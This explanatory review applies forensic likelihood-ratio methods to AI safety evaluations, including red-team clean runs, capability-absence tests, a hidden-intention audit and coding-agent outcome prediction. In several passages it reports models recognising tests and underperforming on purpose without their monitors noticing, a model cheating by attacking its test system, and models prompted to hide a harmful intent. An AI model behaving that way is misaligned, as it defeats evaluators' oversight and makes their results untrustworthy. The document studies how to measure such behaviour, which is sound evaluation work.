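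A single case can have this effect. Ramos and colleagues built an artificial set of 1,000 LRs under each hypothesis and gave one H2-true case a very high LR. This pushed the ECE curve above the neutral one for some prior odds, but barely showed in the Tippett plot. They identified the case by plotting each case's contribution to the total. Capping the LRs would limit the effect of such errors, but a laboratory also needs enough H2-true cases to notice them. An AI evaluator who tests 20 models known to lack a capability has only about a 4% chance of seeing an error that occurs in 2 of every 1,000 such models.

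Very low prior odds are common in some kinds of work. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* describes a search through a list of 100,000 guns, each equally likely to have fired the shot. An LR of 10,000 for one gun gives posterior odds of about 1 to 10. If the correct LR were 500, the posterior odds would be 1 to 200. A developer that screened many small AI models for a capability that hardly any of them had would also face very low prior odds, and could get false alarms even with a good Cllr.

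### Better systems need more data

The 21 glass runs also varied considerably. Cllr on the test set was 0.063 in the run that had looked worst when Vergeer was choosing versions, and 0.023 in the one that had looked best. The runs averaged 0.034, compared with 0.022 for an older system at the same institute that passes its output through a separate calibration step, though the uncertainty ranges of the two averages overlap slightly.

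Theory would not predict this result if both systems were well calibrated. Vergeer's ranking of LR systems, first published in 2023 and described in the previous section, places direct models of the measurements above similarity scores, because discarding information does not, on average, improve performance under a proper scoring rule. But a model that has to describe 18 elements at once is much harder to calibrate well than one that only has to convert a single score.

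The ranking also compares how much data each type of system needs. The best-performing type models the measurements directly and treats the suspect's window, for example, as a fixed object, estimating its properties only from glass taken from that window. This requires many measurements in every case. The type that is easiest to build performs worst. It uses a similarity score and treats the window as a random draw from a population of windows, so data on other windows can help. Vergeer found an attractive compromise that models the measurements directly but treats the window as a random draw. It performs well and needs relatively little data.

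Vergeer still wants the neural network to succeed because its LRs keep similarity and typicality separate, which makes them easier to explain. But how an LR was produced doesn't matter to someone who only wants to update their odds, as long as it is well calibrated on suitable data.

### Whose likelihood ratio?

In court, the juror has the prior odds and the expert has the LR. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (Lund and Iyer, 2017), by two NIST statisticians, argues that Bayesian decision theory does not support combining the two. The theory describes how a person should revise their own beliefs using their own LR. The paper disputes that the theory requires experts to report LRs for others to use.

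Their main reason is that an LR contains personal judgements. H1 and H2 usually each cover several scenarios. The numerator of the LR is then the average probability of the evidence across the H1 scenarios, weighted by how plausible each scenario is if H1 is true. The denominator is a similar average for H2. Two people who weight the scenarios differently will get different LRs from the same evidence.

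The effect can be large for AI tests. In an invented example from the first section, a low score has an LR of 1/25, because 2% of capable models and 50% of incapable ones score low. Suppose those figures are right for models that try their best, but a reader thinks 10% of capable models would recognise the test and fail it on purpose. For this reader, the probability of a low score from a capable model is 0.9 × 2% + 10%, or 11.8%, and the LR is only about 1/4. A developer who ignored that possibility would still report 1/25.

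Lund and Iyer would let experts report LRs, but ask them to show how much the LR varies across all the statistical models that meet a stated standard of reasonableness, and to repeat this with stricter and looser standards.

Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, call the objection a straw man. They agree that jurors must form their own LR and say that nobody has recommended otherwise. After hearing the expert's explanation and the cross-examination, a juror can accept, reject or adapt the expert's LR. They also reject the idea of a "true" LR from which the expert's figure might deviate, because they think an LR describes what a particular person knows. They worry about the practical consequences as well, since someone raised Lund and Iyer's argument in an Australian court case 11 days after it appeared. Aitken, Nordgaard and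 colleagues (2018), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, a commentary on the article of the same name, also criticise the claim that theory does not support using LRs to convey information.

The two sides agree on who makes the final judgement. But Gittelson and colleagues say little about how a juror who knows nothing about glass chemistry could sensibly reach a different number from the expert's. The phrase "accept, reject or adapt" describes the juror's rights without explaining how to use them.

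### Forming an LR from validation data

Lund and Iyer (2024), in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, propose such a method. Rather than defer to the expert, the recipient should treat the expert's statement itself as the evidence, and ask how often this expert would say such a thing if H1 were true and how often if H2 were true. Lund and Iyer concede that nobody explicitly tells jurors not to use their own LRs, but they quote forensic publications that in their view encourage jurors to defer to the expert.

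In their main example, an expert reports that a fingerprint from a burglary matches a suspect. Alice, who receives the report, assumes that the expert has some skill, but she has no idea how much. Averaging over all the possibilities she considers reasonable, she puts the probability of this report at 8/15 if the print is the suspect's and 2/15 if it isn't, so her LR is 4. She then sees a large study in which examiners reported an identification in 3,663 of 5,969 comparisons of prints from the same finger and in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers. The ratio of those two rates is 418, but Alice's LR rises only to 358 because some of her initial uncertainty remains.

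If the expert reports an LR of a billion without any validation data, Alice's own LR is only about 2. That figure depends heavily on how Lund and Iyer chose to represent her ignorance, and another recipient could reasonably be more trusting. The more general conclusion is sounder, that a very large LR from an untested method should not change a reader's beliefs very much.

Validation data can also show that a seemingly uninformative answer favours one hypothesis. In a study of cartridge cases, examiners answered "inconclusive" in 11 of 1,090 same-gun comparisons and 735 of 2,180 different-gun comparisons. Their "inconclusive" therefore has an LR of about 1/33, which is fairly strong evidence for different guns. Anthropic's "inconclusive" result on influence campaigns might also favour one hypothesis, but a reader would need to know how often capable and incapable models produce that result.

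The same method works with small numbers. Suppose an AI test flags all five models known to have a capability and none of 20 known to lack it. The observed rates are 100% and 0%, so their ratio is infinite. If we start by treating every possible rate as equally likely, we would expect the test to flag 6/7 of models with the capability and 1/22 of those without it, which gives an LR of about 19.

Calibration brings the two positions closer together. As Alice sees more validation data from a calibrated system, her own LR should move closer to the reported one, and she then has good reason to adopt it. This holds only if she accepts that the validation cases resemble the case at hand. Lund and Iyer assume she does, so their method does not make the choice of data any less open to dispute.

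Lund and Iyer also object to calling a method "validated", as if it became valid after a certain number of tests. In the fingerprint example, Alice's LRs for "inconclusive" and "exclusion" settle after about 500 comparisons, but her LR for an identification is still rising after 5,000. They would prefer experts to publish a table listing the conditions and result of every test. They admit that few jurors will do the calculations, but the lawyers on each side could use the table to show which results are relevant.

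### How people respond to likelihood ratios

Experiments on lay readers suggest what happens without such help. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, reviewed 17 papers that presented numerical LRs to members of the public, students, former jurors or criminal justice professionals. Many of the experiments asked participants for their odds before and after they saw the evidence. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the LR that a participant effectively used, which can be very different from the one they were shown.

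Most studies that tested whether people give more weight to larger LRs found that they do. However, the reviewers suspect that this happens only when the LRs being compared fall on either side of a threshold somewhere between 100 and 450. In one experiment, participants who answered in odds responded about equally to LRs of 100 and one million for a shoe print, though not for DNA. If the threshold is real, it would be a particular problem for AI evaluations, because evaluators with only a few dozen known models could rarely justify an LR above 100. Many readers might then treat LRs of 2 and 20 as much the same.

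Other formats have problems too. Instead of an LR, some of the studies gave the probability that a random person would match. In one of them, 18% of the participants who compared two of these probabilities thought 1 in 100,000 was stronger evidence than 1 in 10 million. The reviewers conclude that existing research does not show which format is best. None of the studies tested a verbal version that keeps the structure of an LR, such as "much more probable if H1 were true than if H2 were true".

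## Red-team results reported as likelihood ratios

In red-teaming, testers try to make an AI model produce harmful output. If they fail, the developer may report a rate of zero, and readers have to judge how reassuring that is. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs proposes that developers publish an "achieved likelihood ratio" with each such result, along with the number of trials and the assumptions behind it. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials. The proposal would bring AI reports closer to forensic ones, but Kaur calculates the ratio from a formula and does not check it on models of known status.

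### The likelihood ratio of a clean run

Kaur's main hypotheses concern how often a model produces harmful output, not whether it has a dangerous capability. H1 is that the rate is elevated (p1), and H2 is that it is acceptable (p2). In most of Kaur's examples, p2 is half of p1 because a 50% reduction is the most common claim in safety reports.

Suppose that every prompt is an independent trial with the same chance of harm. A model with rate p1 gets through one prompt without harm with probability 1 − p1, and through n prompts with probability (1 − p1)^n. The same reasoning gives (1 − p2)^n for an acceptable model, so the LR of a clean run is

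LR = [(1 − p1) / (1 − p2)]^n

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If p1 is 0.1% and p2 is 0.05%, a clean run has a probability of 0.594 under H1 and 0.771 under H2, so the LR is 0.77. A reader who thought there was a 10% chance that the rate was elevated should lower that to 7.9%.

Each additional harmful output roughly doubles the likelihood ratio, because it replaces a factor of (1 − p1)/(1 − p2), which is almost 1, with a factor of p1/p2, which is 2.

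| Harmful outputs in 520 prompts | Probability if H1 | Probability if H2 | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 |
| 1 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 1.54 |
| 2 | 8.0% | 2.6% | 3.09 |
| 3 | 1.39% | 0.22% | 6.18 |

The Cllr for this test, which Kaur does not calculate, can be derived from these figures. If the assumptions hold, the LRs are perfectly calibrated, and the number of harmful outputs approximately follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.52 under H1 and 0.26 under H2. The average penalty is then 0.972 bits in H1-true cases and 0.966 in H2-true cases, so Cllr is about 0.97. This is barely better than an uninformative system and worse than the 0.85 of Morrison's weakest calibrated system. In addition, 59% of models with the elevated rate would have a clean run and therefore get a misleading LR.

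The same 520 prompts distinguish the two hypotheses better when harms are more common. With rates of 1% under H1 and 0.5% under H2, Cllr falls to about 0.74 and a clean run has an LR of about 1/14. A single harmful output has an LR of about 1/7, which still favours the acceptable rate, because H1 predicts about five harmful outputs and H2 only two or three. At least four harmful outputs are needed to favour H1. Kaur points out that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single failure, and calculates that for a benchmark of this size this happens when the elevated rate is above about 0.13%.

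### How many prompts a developer needs

A developer can solve the formula for n to find how many clean prompts are needed to reach a given LR. Kaur's results, again with p2 at half of p1, are below.

| LR of a clean run | p1 = 1% | p1 = 0.1% | p1 = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 1/10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 1/100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Testing for a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many prompts. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for a tenfold update at a rate of 1% but not at 0.1%. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean run could not halve a reader's odds if the elevated rate were below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for such rare harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

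These sample sizes show how strong the evidence from a clean run would be, but not how likely a developer is to get one. A model with an acceptable rate of 0.5% has only a 10% chance of getting through 458 prompts without a harmful output. With enough prompts for a hundredfold update, the chance falls to about 1%. When p2 is half of p1, the chance is always roughly equal to the LR, so stronger results are proportionally less likely. To have a good chance of a clean run, a developer therefore needs a model whose rate is well below p2. A model with a rate of 0.01% would get through the 458 prompts about 96% of the time.

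The strength of evidence that a developer needs depends on costs and prior odds. Suppose that deploying an unsafe model is L times as costly as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Deployment is then the better choice if the posterior odds of H1 are at most 1/L, which requires

LR ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

With L = 100 and even prior odds, the LR must be 1/100 or lower, which takes 915 clean prompts if p1 is 1%. Someone who starts with a 10% probability of H1 needs 478, and someone who starts at 1% needs only two, because prior odds of 1 to 99 are already almost low enough. A developer with a very optimistic prior could therefore justify deployment with almost no testing, which is a reason to publish the LR as well as the decision.

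### What counts as a trial

In the formula, n must be the number of independent trials. Each prompt in a fixed benchmark is usually one trial. In an adaptive campaign, where a tester uses each response to decide what to try next, the whole campaign is one trial. An expert who sends a hundred connected probes has therefore run one trial, and an independent repeat would require starting again with a different tester or random seed. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the framework by counting the probes separately.

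Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 as an example of an ambiguous count. The model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The exact 95% interval for the share of prompts with such a response is 0.33% to 3.09%. Readers can't work out the share of all responses that were worse than a refusal, which matters more to users, from the published figures.

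Testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests that produce harmful output under repeated sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced harmful output. After 10,000 samples per request, 74.0% had done so at least once. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%. Two models with the same result on a single pass can therefore behave differently when millions of people use them.

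More recent reports also count different things. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at selected zero or near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's denominator was the number of tasks, each attempted 30 times. Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these numbers can simply serve as n in a formula for independent trials.

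A percentage without a count can hide which hypothesis the evidence supports. If a developer rounds to whole percentages, 0 and 4 harmful outputs in 1,000 both become 0%. When the LR compares a harmful-output rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05%, 0 harmful outputs give an LR of 0.61, which favors the lower rate, and 4 give an LR of 9.7, which favors the higher rate.

### Clustered prompts

Even a large set of prompts may contain few independent trials. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others. Statisticians describe the loss of information with a design effect:

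design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts contain about as much information as 153 independent ones. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, the LR of a clean run weakens from 1/14 to about 1/2.

Kaur warns that this correction is only rough for a run with no harmful outputs, and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets each family have its own harm rate. With the same family size and correlation, that model gives an LR of about 1/3.6. Clustering weakens the evidence under both methods, but an evaluator who had to report a single number would still have to choose between them.

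Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for related questions, so that a family with perfectly correlated results counts as one observation. This method works for ordinary pass rates but not for a clean run, where every score equals the average and the standard error is zero however the prompts are grouped. A hierarchical model avoids this problem. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software for such models, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. The software represents repeated attempts within questions, questions within topics and topics within fields. It shares information between groups, so it can handle tests with fewer than 20 data points, but with so few data the results depend heavily on the evaluator's choice of prior.

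### Positive controls

An adaptive campaign can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed benchmark. For these campaigns, Kaur replaces the harm rates with q1 and q2, the probabilities that a procedure elicits harm if H1 is true and if H2 is true. (Kaur's own symbol for the latter is q0.) The formula for n clean campaigns is otherwise the same:

LR = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q2)]^n

If a procedure succeeds against 90% of models with the elevated risk and 10% of acceptable ones, a single clean campaign has an LR of 1/9. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match this at per-prompt rates of 0.1% for elevated-risk models and 0.05% for acceptable ones. If the procedure instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five clean campaigns would have an LR of only about 1/8. If the two success rates were equal, the LR would always be 1. To weigh a negative result, evaluators therefore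 need the success rate against acceptable models as well as the attack success rate they commonly report.

To estimate q1, an evaluator needs a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the capability or the elevated risk. Kaur notes that AI developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them. Estimating q2 is harder still because it requires models known to be acceptable. If an evaluator can only put an upper limit on q2, they can use that limit in the formula, and the result will understate the evidence from a clean run.

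Error rates estimated from few controls are quite uncertain. In the earlier example, where a test flags all five capable models and none of 20 incapable ones, the same estimated rates give a clean result an LR of about 1/7. A second independent clean result would bring the combined LR to about 1/26. Squaring the unrounded LR for one result would give about 1/45, which overstates the evidence because both results depend on the same uncertain estimates.

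The choice of control also affects q1. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model a set of tests that can reveal different levels of danger, each of which may fail to do so. In their model, the highest level detected is only a lower bound on what the AI system can do. A system that has just crossed a threshold is the easiest to miss, since few tests lie between the threshold and its true level. A control far above the threshold would therefore give too high a value of q1 for a new model barely above it.

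Models may also recognise a test and hold back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could strategically underperform without its monitors noticing, in tests that pushed it to evade them. Suppose that 10% of capable models would always hold back, while the controls do not. One clean campaign under the procedure with rates of 90% and 10% then has an LR of about 1/5 instead of 1/9. Five clean campaigns would nominally have an LR of 1/59,049, but the correct value is about 1/6. Further campaigns cannot help against a model that holds back every time. Kaur uses information theory to make the same point, arguing that the results are limited in how much they can reveal together because they all pass through one decision by the model.

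Kaur also says that a reproducible finding supports capability with an LR of 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure produces such a finding by mistake, and that a clean result has an LR of about 1. These figures are inconsistent. The LR of a finding is the procedure's detection rate divided by ε, so it equals 1/ε only if the procedure detects every capable model, and in that case a clean result would be very strong evidence of incapability. If the procedure detects 2% of capable models and ε is 0.1%, a finding has an LR of 20, not 1,000, and a clean result has an LR of 0.98. Interpreting either result therefore requires a positive control to estimate the detection rate.

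### A formula that still needs validation

The LR of 0.77 depends on the assumption that an elevated rate is exactly 0.1% and an acceptable one exactly 0.05%. Real models' rates will vary. If half of the models with an elevated rate were at 0.1% and half at 1%, the LR of a clean run on 520 prompts would be 0.39. Kaur acknowledges that published estimates of harm rates are sparse and that the rates in the examples are assumptions. The rates also depend on the scoring rule, since a stricter judge will count more outputs as harmful.

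The same clean run can be strong evidence on one question and almost none on another. In one of OpenAI's tests, models faced extremely hard hacking problems and could cheat by attacking other parts of the test system. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Sol serves as a kind of positive control, although the test measures a tendency, not a capability. If the cases were independent, just ten clean ones would give an LR of about 1/2,900 for the hypothesis that Astra attacks as often as Sol, against the hypothesis that it attacks in 1% of cases.

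In another test, Sol exploited weaknesses in a safety check in 0.3% of cases, while Astra never tried to bypass it. It would take about 1,500 independent cases without an exploit to reach a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of a 0.15% rate over a 0.3% rate. OpenAI cautions that the absence of attacks on the planted targets does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world.

In forensic terms, Kaur's LR is the output of a statistical model that nobody has yet validated. If 70% of models known to have an elevated rate and 75% of models known to be acceptable had clean runs on the same 520 prompts, the correct LR would be 0.93 instead of 0.77. Detecting such a small difference would take many reference models.

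Establishing each model's status would also take a lot of testing. An evaluator would need roughly 30,000 independent prompts per model to tell a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% with a 5% chance of error in either direction. Importance sampling could reduce the amount of testing needed. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to make harmful output more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a given harmful output, that output counts as 1/1,000 of a harm. With this method, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

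Kaur's limit on rare harms assumes that the evaluator simply counts harmful outputs in independent trials, so it does not apply directly to these weighted estimates. But the weighted method requires access to the model's internals, and each estimate applies to one request. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so they used the estimates to predict the average and worst-case risk on new requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) similarly uses the probabilities for evaluation prompts to forecast how risk grows with the scale of deployment. Such forecasts depend on the new prompts being similar enough to the old ones. Kaur's LR has the same limitation, because a run with no harmful outputs on one set of prompts places no upper limit on the harm rate for a different set.

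### Testing whether a capability is absent

A significance test needs fewer assumptions because it does not require an acceptable rate. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi ask when an evaluator can conclude that a model's success rate on a dangerous task is below a threshold, p0. A capability counts as "absent" in this sense if the rate is below p0, even if the model could still sometimes succeed.

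If the true success rate were p0 or higher, the probability of seeing no successes in n independent trials would be at most (1 − p0)^n. For a threshold p0 of 1%, this falls below 5% at 299 trials, which is also Kaur's figure for keeping what she calls false certification below 5%. With one success, the evaluator would need 473 trials to meet the same 5% limit. Zero successes in 100 trials would not be enough, because a model with a 1% success rate would produce that result 37% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that several widely cited negative findings come from tests too small for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims imply.

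Passing such a test at the 5% level gives an LR of 1/20 only if the alternative is a model that never succeeds. A model with a success rate of 1% has a 5% chance of producing no successes in the 299 trials, and one with a rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance, so the LR for these two rates is about 1/4.5. The significance test limits how often an evaluator would wrongly clear a model at or above the threshold, whatever share of models are dangerous. It does not give the probability that a model that passed is below the threshold. An LR combined with a prior can give that probability, but only if the rates behind the LR are realistic.

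Each additional capability tested is another chance to clear a model wrongly. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use two standard corrections for this, Bonferroni and Simes. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With ten capabilities, each test would have to meet a 0.5% level instead of 5%, and the number of clean trials needed for a 1% threshold would rise from 299 to 528 per capability.

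Their other way of making tests more efficient is the sequential probability ratio test, in which the evaluator updates an LR after every trial and stops once it is high or low enough. To distinguish a success rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, with error rates of about 5%, the limits would be 19 and 1/19. Each failure lowers the LR by about 0.5%, and each success doubles it, cancelling about 138 failures. A model that never succeeded would reach the lower limit after 585 trials, while one with a success rate of 0.5% would take roughly 1,700 on average to reach either limit. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that sequential testing needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent, with the same guarantees as a fixed test.

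Stopping early does not make the LR more accurate. If prompts are clustered or the model performs below its ability, the sequential test may just produce a wrong result sooner. The test also assumes that the evaluator chooses trials as planned, which red-teamers rarely do, since they pursue whatever seems to be working.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) proposes e-values for this situation. An e-value measures evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the e-value averages at most 1, so it can reach 20 or more at most 5% of the time. A calibrated LR has the same property when H2 is true. With suitably constructed e-values, an auditor can choose each trial based on earlier results and stop at any time without raising the false-positive rate above its limit. Adaptive red-teamers could then make valid statistical claims about the failures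 they find, but a campaign that finds none would still need a positive control to show that it could have found one.

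## Does calibration carry over to new models and tasks? An audit score and an outcome predictor

To convert a new model's test result into an LR, an evaluator has to rely on data from other models. In speaker recognition, this transfer can fail without warning. STBU-1 ranked speakers as well in other languages as in English, but its LRs for the other languages were badly wrong. Several groups checked AI systems for similar failures in 2026. None tested a dangerous capability, but one study measured how far a score in the form of a log LR was from the correct log LR.

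### A score for hidden intentions

A system prompt is the instructions a language model receives before a conversation begins. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) tries to tell from a model's ordinary answers which system prompt it received. Under H1 in the main test, the prompt told the model that it secretly wants to harm the user but has no opportunity to do so, and that it should act helpful, harmless and honest. Under H2, the model had only its default prompt.

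The model, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, is small by current standards, with seven billion parameters. Under each prompt, it answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after a cashier gives too much change, four times each. Amram removed answers with telltale words and used another copy of Olmo to remove any that seemed harmful or unusual. Amram could not see any secret intention in the remaining answers.

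The score comes from Olmo's base model, the version that existed before its developers trained it to act as an assistant. A base model gives a probability to any continuation of a text. The calculation has four steps:

1. Write a short description of a secretly harmful assistant above the question, and find the probability that the base model gives to the answer.
2. Do the same with a neutral description.
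3. Take the natural logarithm of each probability and subtract the second from the first.
4. Add up the results for answers to 30 different questions.

If the base model's probabilities were correct and the answers were independent, the total would be the natural logarithm of the LR for all 30 answers. Amram measures discrimination with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen H1-true case scores higher than a randomly chosen H2-true case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.62 for single answers and 0.94 for sums over 30 answers. When Amram asked models which prompt had produced the answers, GPT-4.1 reached 0.48 and Olmo itself 0.36.

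### Good ranking, wrong likelihood ratios

Amram then tested whether the score could be used directly as a log LR. Logistic calibration, which fits a straight line from score to log LR, should give a slope of 1 and an offset of 0 if the score is already a correct log LR. Across eight pairs of hypotheses, the slopes for single answers ranged from 0.11 to 0.75 and were typically around 0.3, so the score greatly overstated the strength of the evidence.

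For secret harm against no prompt, the slope was 0.19 and the offset for sums of 30 answers was −2.13. If 30 answers had a total score of 6.9, that would look like an LR of 1,000 for secret harm. The corrected log LR would be 0.19 × 6.9 − 2.13, or about −0.8, which is an LR of 0.44. The raw score would raise a reader's probability of secret harm from 1% to 91%, but the corrected score would lower it to about 0.4%.

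The offset is easy to miss in single answers because, spread over 30 answers, it is only −0.07 each, which changes an LR by 7%. But the errors are all in the same direction, so together they change the combined LR by a factor of more than eight.

The slope is low because the scores vary too much. When calibrated log LRs follow bell curves, their variance equals the distance between the two means. Amram's score has an AUC of 0.62 for single answers, but a calibrated score with the same distance between its means would have an AUC of 0.75. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, these two figures imply that the means are about 0.9 apart and the variance is about 4.4. Dividing 0.9 by 4.4 gives 0.2, close to the slope Amram found.

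The error comes from using the base model's probabilities instead of those of the model that wrote the answers. When Amram calculated the same ratio using that model and its real system prompts, the slopes were between about 0.9 and 1.4. Auditors usually can't do this because they don't know the real prompts.

Amram summarises the overall quality of the scores with log-loss, which is cross-entropy calculated with natural logarithms. The calculation uses even prior odds and weights both hypotheses equally, so dividing log-loss by ln 2 (0.693) gives Cllr. Amram does not report Cllr, so the values in the table, all for sums of 30, are converted from the published log-losses.

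| Hypotheses | AUC | Cllr, raw score | Cllr, calibrated | Cllr, best straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret harm or no prompt | 0.94 | 3.05 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Secret harm or secret friendship | 0.88 | 1.10 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Love of owls or of trains, in text | 0.96 | 2.35 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Love of owls or of trains, in number sequences | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Love of owls or no prompt, in number sequences | 0.70 | 9.88 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

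For secret harm against no prompt, log-loss was 2.115 before calibration and 0.349 afterwards. The raw score ranked the answers well, but its Cllr was 3.05, about three times what always reporting an LR of 1 would give. The owl and train comparisons had the same AUC for text and number sequences, but the raw score was seriously misleading for text and nearly correct for number sequences.

### Calibrating on the audited model

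The calibrated column shows what an auditor could achieve with access to the audited model. The auditor gives the model each system prompt, scores its answers, and fits the slope and offset to the scored answers. Amram fitted the line on half the questions, tested it on the other half, and repeated this for 20 random splits. The last column uses a line fitted to the test half itself, so no straight line could do much better. The auditor's line did almost as well for single answers and removed most of the avoidable loss for sums of 30.

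The corrected sums tended to understate the evidence. Amram calls this the safe direction for an auditor to err, but an auditor who understates the evidence for a secret desire to harm could miss a dangerous model.

Calibration on other data did not work. Amram fitted the line to answers from a different model family, Qwen2.5, while still scoring them with the Olmo base model. Well-calibrated LRs would have had a slope of 1 on the test answers, but the slopes ranged from 0.1 to 8. At a slope of 0.1, a reported LR of 20 should be only about 1.3, and at a slope of 8, a reported LR of 2 should be 256. An evaluator could not tell which error to expect without labelled answers from the new model.

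Calibration also carried over poorly when the hypotheses changed. Amram fitted a calibration line to number sequences from models told to love owls or eagles, then applied it to the comparison between secret harm and no prompt. Log-loss was 0.90, equivalent to a Cllr of 1.30. This is better than the raw score's 3.05, but it is still above 1, so a reader would do better to ignore the result. Amram concludes that calibration data should come from the audited model and the same pair of hypotheses, which is close to the forensic rule that validation data should match the case.

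The choice of hypotheses alone can also mislead. Amram tested a general description of an assistant with a hidden intention against the neutral description. Compared with answers given without a prompt, the resulting score distinguished answers from the secret-harm model very well and answers from a model openly told to love owls perfectly. A high score therefore mostly showed that the model had some special prompt. An auditor who considered only "hidden intention" and "no prompt" would have wrongly concluded that the owl-loving model had a hidden intention.

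These results are from one independent researcher and two families of 7B models. The intentions came from a system prompt, whereas a real hidden objective would more likely come from training. Amram cites work by Lamerton and Roger in which audits largely failed to find a narrow secret loyalty trained into a model. If prompting a model with a hypothesis does not reproduce what training would have done, the calibration and validation data will both have that fault, as in the West Yorkshire voice case.

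The study also concerns intentions, not capabilities. An auditor can create H1-true cases for an intention by writing a prompt, but a prompt cannot give a model a skill it lacks.

### Predicting whether coding agents will succeed

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) is more closely related to capabilities. It studies coding agents, which are language models that work on software tasks over many steps. Each step costs money, so an evaluator could save by stopping a run once its outcome is clear. Cao tested a predictor that reads the agent's actions and the resulting feedback, and gives separate probabilities for success and failure. The run stops when either probability reaches 95%.

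Cao used 4,989 recorded runs by ten models on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. For each model, Cao trained the predictor on runs by the other nine and compared the predictor's confidence at the stopping point with how often it was right. The predictor reached a decision in 2,822 of the runs.

A probability of success depends on how often the agent succeeds in general, so a predictor trained on weak agents will underestimate a strong agent's chances. Cao corrected for this by multiplying the predicted odds by the ratio of the new agent's odds of success to those of the training agents, as Bayes' rule requires. The correction reduced average overconfidence from 0.106 to 0.042 for failure predictions, but only from 0.019 to 0.017 for success predictions. It uses the new agent's true success rate, which an evaluator would not know in advance, but a system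 that reported LRs would not need the correction.

A change in base rates can badly affect a predictor. All of Gemini 3 Pro's test runs counted as successes, but the predictor forecast failure for 25 of them, with an average confidence of 96%. Cao left this result out of the main analysis because the correction doesn't work when an agent never fails. The calibration of failure predictions also can't be checked with this agent's runs alone, since they include no failures.

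### Two errors that persisted

Cao retrained the predictor each time, which alone might explain the differences between agents. To test this, Cao left out two agents at once and used one predictor for both, for all 45 pairs. The median difference between the two agents' errors was 0.018 for success predictions and 0.039 for failure predictions. Both medians were below 0.05, the minimum Cao had decided before the test would count as evidence of a broad problem.

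But two combinations of agent and outcome had much larger errors. The predictor was overconfident by 0.14 when it forecast success for GPT-5 mini, and by 0.11 when it forecast failure for Claude Opus 4.6. Both errors persisted when Cao changed the training agents, resampled the tasks, split them in half and moved the stopping threshold. However, Cao could not check the Claude Opus 4.6 error at the highest threshold, because the predictor forecast too few failures there.

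An error of 0.14 can greatly distort the odds when the stated probability is near 1. In the tests with one agent left out, the predictor forecast success in 235 of GPT-5 mini's runs with an average confidence of 97%, but only 78% of them succeeded. The predicted odds were about 32 to 1, and the actual odds were 3.6 to 1. Correcting for base rates reduced the average confidence to about 93%, which still overstated the odds by a factor of more than three. An evaluator who looked only at the average over all agents would have seen an error of 0.017 and missed this problem.

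Cao then trained new predictors on TerminalBench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, and looked for the same errors. The predictor for GPT-5 mini never gave success a high enough probability to count as a forecast of success, so its error could not be measured. The predictor for Claude Opus 4.6 forecast failure 45 times and was overconfident by 0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.26. This interval includes both zero and the original error of 0.11. The pattern did not replicate, but the test was too small to show that the error had gone away.

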